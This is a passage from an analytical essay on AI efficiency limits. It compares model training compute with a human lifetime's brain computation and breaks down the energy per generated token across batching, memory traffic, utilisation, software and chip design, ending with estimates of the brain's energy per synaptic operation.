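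The claim covers only most of this year's Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the strongest may have used more than 10^26 FLOPs. He guesses 3 x 10^26 for Claude Fable 5, released in June, and about 1.5 x 10^27 for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. Other companies may also need more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

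| Training run | FLOP | Orders above a human lifetime | Total with 4 to 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 as Forethought imagined it | 10^29 | 5 | 9 to 15 |
| Anthropic's next larger model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 x 10^27 | 3.2 | 7.2 to 13.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3 x 10^26 | 2.5 | 6.5 to 12.5 |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 2 | 6 to 12 |

With Anthropic's figure, the midpoint falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 9. Either the industry has already achieved the other three, or those gains were never possible.

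Some of the difference is probably real progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that the training computation needed for a given ability halves every six months, which gives a factor of about 11 over the roughly 20 months since Forethought's note. Davidson has also heard rumours of tenfold gains each year, which would make the factor about 50. So if today's models are as good as the GPT-6 that Forethought had in mind, better methods account for between 1 and 1.7 of the three orders of magnitude, unless progress was even faster than rumoured.

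The rest comes from a forecast that training runs would be larger than they have been. At the working figure of 10^12 FLOP per joule, a run of 10^29 FLOP would use about 28 terawatt-hours, or a fifteenth of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2024. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 28 gigawatt-hours. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, companies did not need to build for the larger run.

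Some of the computation may also have moved out of the training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists several methods that can use a lot of computation and often go uncounted. In distillation, for example, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and the count may leave out the computation the stronger model used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that Anthropic still needs a great deal of computing power for experiments and synthetic data. A person's lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP similarly leaves out the computation in the lives of the child's teachers. Because both totals are incomplete, the gap of two orders of magnitude between a model and a person is less reliable.

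The comparison also measures efficiency only if both learners end up equally able. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as a hundred human lifetimes. The resulting model can answer questions on law, chemistry and dozens of languages, a range no single person can match, but people are still better at some tasks. If one model could replace a hundred people with different specialities, there would be no gap in training efficiency.

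### Words heard and tokens read

People's clearest advantage over AI models is that they learn from far less data. A person who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 160 million by the age of 30, or some 220 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 70,000 times as many.

The gap in computation is far smaller than the gap in training text. Training Llama took about 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, 36 times as much as a human brain performs in a lifetime. The brain therefore does nearly 2,000 times as much computation for each token it hears as Llama did for each token it was trained on. This extra computation may be part of why the brain can learn from so few words. If so, a model that learned the same way would need less text but would not use less electricity.

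Counting only words also makes people look like more efficient learners than they are, because words are a small part of what a person takes in. The eyes send the brain roughly ten million bits a second. At 16 waking hours a day, that adds up to about 8 x 10^14 bytes in 30 years, more than ten times the size of Llama's training text. Most of this visual input is repetitive, though, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People born blind also learn to speak and reason perfectly well without it.

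Evolution further complicates the comparison, because a newborn's brain already has a layout, instincts and rules for learning, while a language model normally starts its first training run with random parameters. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the brain's 10^14 synapses one by one. But it is about as much data as all the words a person hears in 30 years.

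Whether to count evolution depends on what the comparison is for. If evolution counts as training, the total computation includes that done by the brains of countless animals over hundreds of millions of years, and people no longer look efficient. If it counts as design, it corresponds to the experiments researchers ran to design present models, which the 10^26 FLOP figure also leaves out. Forethought's comparison makes sense if evolution counts as design. It shows that a learner as efficient as a person can exist, but not how much searching it would take to find the equivalent for a computer.

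### Brain operations and FLOP

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, so converting their activity to FLOP requires deciding how many operations to count for each pulse. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If the true equivalent is 10^13, a lifetime comes to 10^22 FLOP, and the gap to a 10^26 FLOP training run grows to four orders of magnitude. If it is 10^17, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP and there is no gap.

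Davidson and Houlden allow for this with their range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. Applying the same allowance to Anthropic's figure gives a range of 0 to 4, which makes the total 4 to 14. The lower end of that total then comes entirely from guesses about learners better than the brain.

A reader of their paper objected more broadly to treating software as a single quantity, since training a model and running it are different things. The distinction matters for energy use because the human-lifetime comparison covers only training, and a company can train a model once and then run it for millions of people. Forethought expects other software gains on top of its 12 orders of magnitude but doesn't estimate their size.

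### How well founded the guesses are

Another reader asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should yield a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300, or three million. The known laws of physics hardly limit the answer. Davidson agreed that this estimate was "especially ungrounded" and that the range should be much wider. He had interviewed people with relevant knowledge, asked them to guess, and had others review the results.

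That criticism means the true figure could lie well above or well below the range, so it doesn't favour a low ceiling. One reader thought the top of the range was not extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. He puts the brain's hardware only about six orders of magnitude below the limit for machines that erase bits, so a gain of 14 orders over the brain's learning would be more than twice as large on a logarithmic scale.

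The historical record is of limited help in judging the high estimates. Davidson and Houlden doubted them partly because Epoch AI had found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and no larger gain had turned up. A reader pointed out that this finding measures how much less computation is needed for the same quality, not how much quality improves with the same computation. Davidson conceded that this weakened the argument and knew of no data on improvement at fixed computation. Future data may not settle the question either, because nobody can run the comparison that the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude describes. At 20 tokens per parameter, today's methods would need about 2 x 10^19 tokens to use 10^38 FLOP well, over a million times the amount in Llama's training data.

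### Whether the gains multiply

Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying gains, which is correct only if the gains are independent. Several of the seven overlap. Suppose a student spends a tenth of the day on useful material, and a better curriculum makes the whole day useful. We could call this a tenfold gain in either relevance or quality. Counting both would give a hundredfold gain, when the actual gain is tenfold.

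Davidson and Houlden recognised the risk of overlap and lowered the top of their range from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. A reader then found that the upper guesses add up to 14. Davidson and Houlden corrected the sum but kept 10 for their main results, so the deduction for overlap grew from two orders to four. Nothing in the paper determines how large that deduction should be.

Gains in software may also depend on hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 x 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods might match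 what the old ones do with 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP, a gain of only 2.5 times.

Davidson concludes that the error is small because he thinks companies compare methods every few months, before their computing power has grown much. That is reasonable for a single comparison, but the error adds up over many rounds. With his numbers, eight rounds would give a gain of about four orders of magnitude on the usual measure and just over three with hardware held fixed. The error affects estimates of past gains and extrapolations from them, so it doesn't directly lower the ceiling that Forethought derived from the brain.

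Data may be the more serious constraint. Forethought counts data as software, and one reader argued that much of the recent progress came from using up text that people had already written. More researchers, human or artificial, can't find another supply of existing text as large as the internet. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He replied that most internet text is badly suited to teaching practical skills, so AI systems with plenty of time could write much better lessons. That is plausible, but writing and checking the lessons would also take computation, which the estimate doesn't subtract.

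### Much lower ceilings

Ege Erdil, a co-author of the 200-fold estimate for CMOS chips, and Matthew Barnett are far more sceptical. Davidson and Houlden cite them as doubting that a burst of progress driven by software alone would last for more than one order of magnitude. Their doubt is about how long AI research could keep speeding itself up on fixed hardware, not what algorithms could eventually achieve. The hundredfold saving on GPT-2 doesn't contradict it, because companies were also buying more chips at the time. Both sides could therefore be right if algorithms can still improve greatly but getting near their limits requires much more computing power for experiments.

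If the transformer is close to physically optimal, as Dettmers claims, the ceiling on efficiency gains is much lower. Present training figures don't refute him, because the hundredfold gap between transformers and the brain would disappear if the brain does a hundred times more computation than Forethought assumes. Data efficiency is harder to reconcile with his claim, because people learn language from tens of thousands of times fewer words than a transformer reads. At least one better way of learning from text therefore exists, however much computation it requires.

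## Where the energy of one AI answer goes

How much efficiency AI can still gain depends partly on what counts as waste. A data centre manager might count the energy used by idle servers, a chip designer the energy used to fetch numbers from memory, and a physicist the energy used to erase bits. Litowitz and colleagues include all three in their estimate. They put the energy needed to generate a token at 1.8 joules and the Landauer bound for its 12 bits at 3.4 x 10^-20 joules, a ratio of 5 x 10^19.

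### Three factors in the gap

At their figure of 10^12 FLOP per token, each operation uses 1.8 picojoules (pJ, or 10^-12 joules). Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.71 pJ per operation at its peak FP16 rate. An ideal circuit that erases ten bits per operation, as Forethought assumes, would use 2.9 x 10^-8 pJ. These figures split the ratio into three factors:

| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| Actual energy per operation, over the H100's at peak | 2.5 |
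| The H100's energy per operation at peak, over ten ideal erasures | 2.5 x 10^7 |
| Erasures in 10^12 operations, over the token's 12 bits | 8 x 10^11 |

Programmers and data-centre operators can reduce the first factor, and chip designers can reduce the second. The third is by far the largest, and nobody knows how much of it is avoidable. The 12 bits measure how many tokens the model could have produced, not the work of choosing the right one. Similarly, 12 bits can specify almost any chess move, with six for the square a piece leaves and six for the square it reaches, but finding a good move can take billions of steps. A reversible computer could avoid most of the erasures, but it would still have to do the operations.

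Some of the third factor has already proved avoidable. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token to a few of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 70 billion operations per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters, needs about 800 billion. Zhao and colleagues report that mixture-of-experts models perform as well as models that use all their parameters, or better.

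The figure of 10^12 FLOP is therefore high for many current models. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a token needs 2 x 10^11 operations. At 1.8 joules per token, the first factor rises to about 13 and the third falls to 1.7 x 10^11. The total gap stays the same, but the part that programmers and operators can close is five times larger.

Measurements of open models show how much the first factor varies. The Llama figure below comes from a table in Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models come from Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Where Do the Joules Go?*

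| Case | Energy per token | Operations per token | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.8 J | 10^12 | 1.8 pJ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chat | 2.1 J | 8.1 x 10^11 | 2.5 pJ |
| Qwen 3 32B, chat | 0.15 J | 6.4 x 10^10 | 2.4 pJ |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 0.31 J | 6.4 x 10^10 | 4.9 pJ |
| Qwen 3 235B (22 billion active), reasoning | 0.4 J | 4.4 x 10^10 | 9 pJ |

The measured figures cover only the GPUs. They also leave out the operations used to read the prompt, so the last column is somewhat too high. Energy per token is hard to interpret without the model's size. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports 1.72 joules per token, almost the same as the worked example. But that measurement used a single A100, an older Nvidia chip whose memory is far too small for a model that needs 10^12 operations per token.

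### Outside the AI chip

Google has published the most complete account of the energy used by a working AI service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) metered the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. According to MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data*, the AI chips used 58% of that energy, the processors and memory in their servers 25%, idle machines 10%, and cooling, power conversion and other overhead 8%.

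The idle machines are there for sudden peaks in demand and for breakdowns, so a company can't simply switch them off. Perfecting both cooling and power conversion would save only 8%. Even if everything outside the AI chips used no energy, an answer would take only 1.7 times less energy. The split is fairly similar in other servers. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), GPUs typically used over 60% of the energy and fans only a few percent.

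What a measurement includes can change the published figure by more than these savings would. Elsworth and colleagues calculate that the narrower method common in benchmarks would have given 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt.

### Moving data and doing arithmetic

Inside the chip, the energy depends on how many operations each part does and how many bytes each memory delivers. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, write it as

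E = (N₁ x e₁) + (N₂ x e₂) + ... + P x T

where each N is a number of operations or bytes, each e is the energy of one of them, P is the static power that the chip draws whatever it is doing, and T is the time taken. They took the energies from published tests of the A100 and did not adjust them to fit language models. In their main tests, the predictions were still within 3 to 7% of the measured energy on average, so the prices are probably about right.

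| Action on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| Read a bit from memory beside the arithmetic circuits | 1.6 pJ |
| Read a bit from the cache that the whole chip shares | 4.7 pJ |
| Read a bit from the separate memory chips | 13.1 pJ |
| Send a bit to another GPU | 8 pJ |
| One FP16 operation in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ |
| One FP16 operation in a vector unit | 13 pJ |

Of the 13.1 pJ per bit, the memory chips account for only 4.6, close to the 5 pJ that Ho and colleagues used. Moving the bit the rest of the way, across the processor, takes the other 8.5 pJ. Fetching one 16-bit number takes 210 pJ, as much as 300 operations in a matrix unit.

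The last two rows show roughly how much energy control uses. Both units multiply and add 16-bit numbers, but the vector unit uses 18 times as much energy per operation because the matrix unit needs fewer instructions for the same work and its circuits reuse their inputs. Arithmetic probably accounts for only part of the matrix unit's 0.70 pJ. Ho and colleagues put a typical FP16 operation at 0.15 pJ, which suggests that delivering numbers and instructions takes most of the rest.

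Network traffic takes little energy. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to nine experts in each of 61 layers. Each time, about 7,000 numbers go to the expert at one byte each and return at two bytes each, for a total of 11.5 megabytes per token. At 8 pJ per bit, this takes less than a thousandth of a joule. Even a network that used ten times as much energy per bit would use less than 1% of the 1.8 joules in the worked example.

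But transfers over the network take time. Zhao and colleagues calculate that on their links these transfers alone would limit each user to 67 tokens a second, compared with about 1,200 on Nvidia's faster links between 72 GPUs. A chip still draws static power while it waits for data, so a slow network wastes energy mainly by keeping chips waiting.

### Why producing one token at a time is expensive

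A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so each parameter the chip fetches from memory is used for many tokens. But the model has to produce the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every new token.

The model in the worked example would have 500 billion parameters if it used all of them for each token. At 16 bits each, they fill a terabyte. Reading a terabyte from an A100's memory chips takes 105 joules, while the 10^12 operations take only 0.70. A company that served one user at a time would use almost 60 times the 1.8 joules just to read the parameters.

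Companies avoid this by batching, or producing the next token for many users at once. One reading of the parameters then serves all of them. With n requests in the batch, the energy per token for reading and arithmetic is

E = 0.70 + 105/n joules

This comes to 106 joules for one request, 14 for eight, 4 for 32 and 1.05 for 300. Adding the other parts of the service in the proportions Google found gives almost exactly 1.8 joules at a batch size of 300:

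| Part | Energy per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.70 J | 38% |
| Reading parameters | 0.35 J | 19% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.45 J | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.18 J | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.14 J | 8% |

This is only a reconstruction, since it combines Nvidia's chip with Google's data centres and leaves out static power and the on-chip memories. But it shows that 1.8 joules is a reasonable figure for a very large model on a busy service. Better operation could cut this by a factor of about 2.6 at most, because the arithmetic alone takes 0.70 joules. The same model would use about 24 joules per token with batches of eight, and better operation could cut that by a factor of 34.

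Batching also determines how much of the chip's speed a service can use. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the standard rule, called the roofline:

Maximum rate = the smaller of P and B x I

Here P is the chip's peak rate, B is the bytes its memory delivers per second, and I is the operations the program does per byte. Each second, an H100 can do up to 989 x 10^12 FP16 operations and read 3.35 x 10^12 bytes, so it needs 295 operations per byte to run at its peak rate. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per request, or one operation per byte. The chip must therefore process about 295 requests at once to reach its peak, and with a single request it can reach only 0.3% of it.

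Measurements confirm that batching saves energy, though less than the formula suggests. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, also report that serving one request at a time can take much more energy per token than serving full batches. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that some widely quoted figures overstate the energy of an answer by a factor of 4 to 20 because they assume single requests.

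One limit on batching is the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in a conversation. The model reads this cache again for each new token. Every conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't spread the energy for these reads across conversations. For a text of 10,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B has to read 5.2 gigabytes for each new token, which would take about 0.54 joules on an A100. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache and reads 0.7 gigabytes, which would take 0.07 joules.

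Long answers therefore use more energy both because they contain more tokens and because they leave room in memory for fewer simultaneous requests. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on Nvidia's B200 with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Ordinary chat answers averaged 627 tokens and used 95 joules each, with up to 512 requests running at a time. Answers to hard science questions with reasoning averaged 7,035 tokens and used 2,192 joules each, with only 128 requests able to run at a time.

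A mixture of experts also needs larger batches, because different requests use different experts. With enough requests in a batch, the chips read all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 at each step, although each request uses only 37 billion. The batch must therefore be about 18 times as large as an ordinary model's to share each parameter read among the same number of requests, on average.

Small batches waste arithmetic too. Matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, and when there are too few requests to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that a small Llama model on an A100 did up to 64 times as many operations as it needed. The padding and the data traffic it caused used up to a fifth of the energy beyond static power.

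The last limit on batch size is users' demand for fast answers, since each token takes longer to arrive when the chip serves a larger batch. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that serving a single user of the Chinese model GLM-5 requires reading 21 gigabytes from memory for each token, so a server with eight B200 chips could produce at most 3,047 tokens a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic circuits are.

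### Fu's reply to Dettmers

Dan Fu leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels (the small programs that run on GPUs). In December 2025 he replied to Dettmers that companies were wasting much of the hardware they already had. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20% of the chips' peak, and inference often uses less than 10%. Google executives quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) also concede that actual use can be "much lower than theoretical maximums".

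Litowitz and colleagues instead give 45 to 55% for training clusters. DeepSeek-V3 shows how such different figures can arise. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. That is 49,152 GPU-hours, or 5.55 million tokens per GPU-hour. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives

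6 x 37 x 10^9 = 2.22 x 10^11 FLOP per token

Each GPU therefore did 1.23 x 10^18 operations an hour, or 342 x 10^12 a second. Utilisation was 35% measured against the GPU's FP16 peak of about 989 x 10^12 a second, and 17% measured against its FP8 peak, which is twice as high. DeepSeek did most of the training at FP8.

The result also depends on which operations engineers count. The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others. Only comparisons with earlier tokens are necessary, so half of the comparisons could be skipped, but some engineers count the unnecessary half too.

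| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Share of FP16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 2.2 x 10^11 | 35% | 17% |
| With the necessary half of attention | 2.5 x 10^11 | 39% | 19% |
| With all of attention | 2.8 x 10^11 | 44% | 22% |

The utilisation of one training run can thus be put at anywhere between 17 and 44%. Fu's figure of 20% fits the FP8 peak, which is the better measure of unused capacity but slightly understates utilisation, since some steps still ran at higher precision. Zhao and colleagues identify part of the loss. Chips were idle for about 10% of each training step, and up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled communication instead of arithmetic.

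In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the limits imposed by moving data, and Fu stressed the capacity that better programs could use. For inference, they are largely describing the same problem, since the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle because they are waiting for data. By the roofline rule, an H100 that serves fewer than about 30 requests at a time at FP16 can't reach 10% of its peak, however good the program is. Better software can still help by making room for the chip to serve more requests at once.

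Higher utilisation also saves less energy than it seems to. A chip at 20% of its peak uses less than five times as much energy per operation as one at 100%, because idle circuits draw less power. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), H100 chips running small batches drew a median of 312 watts, less than half their rated 700. Karfakis and colleagues found that the energy used by A100 runs of almost equal length differed by a factor of up to 6.6, so a company can't work out its energy use from running time alone. A company that doubles utilisation needs half as many GPU-hours, but it saves only the static power and the energy for any memory traffic it avoids.

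### Savings from software

The largest reported gains start from poor software. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* describes how programmers raised the output of AMD's MI355X chip on a new DeepSeek model from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second in 26 days. The chip stayed the same, so the 110-fold gain came from software, including a switch to 4-bit parameters. Because the first version had only just begun to work, the result shows how inefficient new software can be but doesn't indicate how much a mature service could gain.

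Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy than a year earlier. The reduction is more impressive because it occurred in a large service that was already running. But the figure compares the median prompt at two dates, so it may also reflect changes in the models and in what people asked.

Using fewer bits for each parameter saves energy mainly by reducing memory traffic. Yang and Armour found that 8-bit versions of models used about a quarter less energy than 16-bit ones, with no measurable loss in overall scores. Chung and colleagues found a median saving of 11% with batches of 65 to 256 requests, but the 8-bit versions used 30% more energy with batches of 8 to 16. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and a small batch involves too little arithmetic for the savings to offset it.

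*Position* (2026), which argues for judging AI services by their energy per token, collects figures showing that 4-bit parameters cut this energy from about 3.5 to 1.2 joules, or to 34%, on an H100 with eight requests. The formula for the worked example gives a similar result, with the energy for eight requests falling from 13.8 to 4 joules, or to 29%, when there are a quarter as many bytes to read. For 300 requests, the energy falls by only a quarter, because batching has already removed most of the energy used for reading.

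Savings from different methods therefore don't simply multiply. *Position* also credits KV cache compression with reducing energy to 31% of the original, but the compressed model served 24 requests at a time and the original served eight. In the worked example, going from eight requests to 24 would alone reduce energy to 37%. Compression helps largely by making room for the larger batch. *Position* multiplies its two reductions to get one-tenth of the original energy, which it labels a projection.

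Some methods improve speed more than efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 can predict an extra token at each step and then check it, and these predictions are right 80 to 90% of the time. This produces answers 1.8 times as fast, but Zhao and colleagues note that it slightly reduces the chips' total output, so it may not save energy on a busy service.

Mixtures of experts are a form of sparsity that skips whole blocks of a model instead of single multiplications by zero. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters, a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion for each token and an ordinary model that uses all 32 billion. The mixture of experts cut operations per token more than tenfold but energy only 3.56-fold, because the chip still has to store all the experts and read many of them.

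Choosing a better model can save more energy than any of these methods. Yang and Armour measured 82 combinations of model and settings on three kinds of hardware, and 61 of them used more energy than another that scored at least as well. The median excess was 2.6 to 4.8 times, depending on the hardware. In the worst case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning used 1,307 watt-hours and scored 77.6, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning used 49 watt-hours and scored 79.5. Many users could make such savings immediately, though the scores come from seven standard tests, which don't cover everything users may want from a model.

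### Savings from newer and more specialised chips

Nvidia's H200 has the same basic design as the H100 but more and faster memory. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* found that the H200 used 61 to 84% as much energy per token as the H100 on ordinary models. The cards also differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole saving.

The B200, one generation newer than the H100, used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons by Chung and colleagues, with a median saving of 35%. Results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports a much larger gain, up to 25 times the H100 generation's performance per watt for its GB300 system on a DeepSeek model. Nvidia chose the best case, and the comparison combines new chips, faster links and better software. Since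 newer chips do only slightly more operations per joule at equal precision, most of that gain must come from lower precision and from less time and energy spent moving data.

New hardware also saves little energy unless the operator adapts the software to it. Karfakis and colleagues simulated clusters in which they doubled the memory capacity, memory speed or arithmetic speed. No upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy with the old settings, but savings reached 31% with new batch sizes and a new division of work among the chips.

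Stacking memory on top of the processor would be a more direct way to reduce the energy used to move data. In another of their simulations, a 250-watt chip with stacked memory generated text 1.85 times as fast as a 400-watt A100 with the same arithmetic circuits. If both chips drew their full power, that would be about three times as many tokens per joule. The best design for generating text had no shared cache, while the best one for training kept a small cache, so a chip designed for just one of these jobs can do it better.

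Some companies go further and design chips only for transformers. Patel and Singh list Etched and d-Matrix among them, and Groq and Cerebras among the makers of other specialised AI chips. Some specialised designs keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself. On an A100, the nearest memory uses about an eighth as much energy per bit as the separate memory chips. If a specialised chip achieved the same ratio, the worked example would use about an eighth as much energy on the chip for a single request, but only 29% less for a batch of 300. The advantage is therefore greatest for users who need very fast answers, because their requests are processed in small batches.

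But such memory takes up a lot of space. An A100 has a shared cache of 40 megabytes, so holding a terabyte of parameters would take the caches of 25,000 A100s. Specialised chips must either have much more memory or each hold only part of a model. A chip that runs only transformers would also lose its value if developers moved to another design. Patel and Singh expect specialised chips to do best where a company runs the same kind of model at large scale for a long time.

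Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that better models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy per answer by a factor of 8 to 20, from a baseline of 0.31 watt-hours on H100 chips. They count only methods already in use or close to it. They combined gains reported in the literature rather than measuring one improved system. Companies that have since bought newer chips have already made some of those gains.

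### Measurements that would settle how much is recoverable

Google has published the energy of its prompts but not the number of operations behind them, while Zhao and colleagues give operations and speeds for DeepSeek-V3 but no metered energy. If a company published both for the same service, along with the batch size and the speed each user received, researchers could calculate the first factor directly. Counts of the bytes read from each memory would then show how much of the energy went to moving data. Karfakis and colleagues have already made such counts for 151 runs on A100 and H100 chips, but not for a commercial service with real users.

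The energy figure also has to come from a meter. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* distinguishes measured energy from provisioned energy, which is calculated as if the equipment draws all the power set aside for it. SemiAnalysis withholds measured values when the sensor data are unreliable. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) warns that the same cluster can produce very different amounts of output depending on its settings and use, so one day's reading would not be enough.

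Engineers also need an agreed best case to compare real runs with. ezyang's *DeepSeek-V3*, a series of worked analyses, starts from the fastest training run that the chips' arithmetic, memory and links would allow, then adds the real delays one by one. The industry benchmark MLPerf now includes DeepSeek-V3, so companies can test their systems on the same model. If they also measured energy use, the difference between the best case and the best actual run would show how much energy better software could still save on existing chips.

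For the third factor, researchers would have to hold answer quality fixed and look for the model that needs the fewest operations, as Yang and Armour did for energy. Each model that needed fewer operations would prove that some of the earlier ones were unnecessary. But no measurement can show that the remaining operations are necessary; that would take a mathematical proof.

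## Whether the human brain marks a limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some take it as proof that computers can still improve a great deal, since eight H100 chips are rated for 280 times as much power and still can't do everything a person can. Others think evolution has come close to the best that physics allows, so computers will stop getting more efficient at about the brain's level. Both conclusions depend on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, which nobody can measure directly.

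### The energy of a synapse firing

A neuron passes its electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, much like a weight in an artificial network, that determines how much a spike affects the receiving neuron. Frank and Edwards therefore treat one synapse firing as roughly comparable to one 8-bit operation, which adds the synapse's weight to a running total. They assume 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each and an average of 0.7 spikes a second:

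10^11 x 10^4 x 0.7 = 7 x 10^14 firings per second

Dividing 20 watts by this rate gives about 29 femtojoules per firing, or 6.7 million kT at body temperature.

Frank and Edwards say the H100 uses 253 femtojoules per FP8 operation and conclude that it is only about eight times less efficient than the brain. But the power and speed they list, 700 watts and 3.96 x 10^15 operations per second, give 177 femtojoules. Reaching 253 would take about 1,000 watts. The listed speed also counts skipped multiplications by zero. Without those, the chip does half as many operations per second and uses 354 femtojoules for each.

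| Chip and method | Energy per operation | Multiple of a synapse firing |
|---|---|---|
| H100, figure on the slide | 253 fJ | 8.8 |
| H100, 700 W over the listed peak | 177 fJ | 6.2 |
| H100, 700 W over the dense peak | 354 fJ | 12 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W, FP8 | 103 fJ | 3.6 |
| Rubin at 1,800 W, FP4 | 51 fJ | 1.8 |

The comparison favours the chips in two more ways. Manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so if a firing does the work of both, every multiple in the table doubles. The chip figures are also best cases, while the brain's 20 watts cover everything it does at its ordinary level of activity. In actual chat, Llama 3.1 405B used about 2.5 picojoules per operation, almost 90 times the energy of a firing.

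Frank and Edwards expect CMOS to improve about eightfold before thermal noise interferes, which would bring their H100 figure almost exactly to the brain's level. They ask whether this is a coincidence, and it probably is, because the match disappears if we use the corrected chip figures or assume a different number of synapses. Ho and colleagues' CMOS limit, scaled to 8 bits, is about 0.84 femtojoules, or 1/34 of the energy of a firing.

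Frank and Edwards' simulations also suggest that computers could use less energy per operation than the brain. Each simulated adiabatic transistor lost about 14,300 times less energy than a synapse uses to fire. An operation needs many transistors, but even an 8-bit multiplier with 1,200 of them would lose about 2.4 femtojoules, still less than the synapse uses.

### How many operations the brain does

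Estimates of the number of synapses in the brain range from 10^14 to 10^15. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) combines this range with the firing rate and power used by Frank and Edwards, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most chips in a survey of 170 AI accelerators that he used for comparison were below the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers came close to it or exceeded it. He expected the gap to narrow and perhaps close over the next decade. At peak, Rubin is already within his range at both FP8 and FP4.

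Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods:

- estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities;
- take a part of the brain whose function programs can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up;
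- use the brain's energy budget and the Landauer bound to set a ceiling;
- use the amount of communication in the brain as a guide.

He relied mostly on the first method, which gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. The third method shows why much higher figures are unlikely. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough power for at most 6.7 x 10^21 bit erasures a second, so the brain can't do more operations per second than that if each one erases at least a bit.

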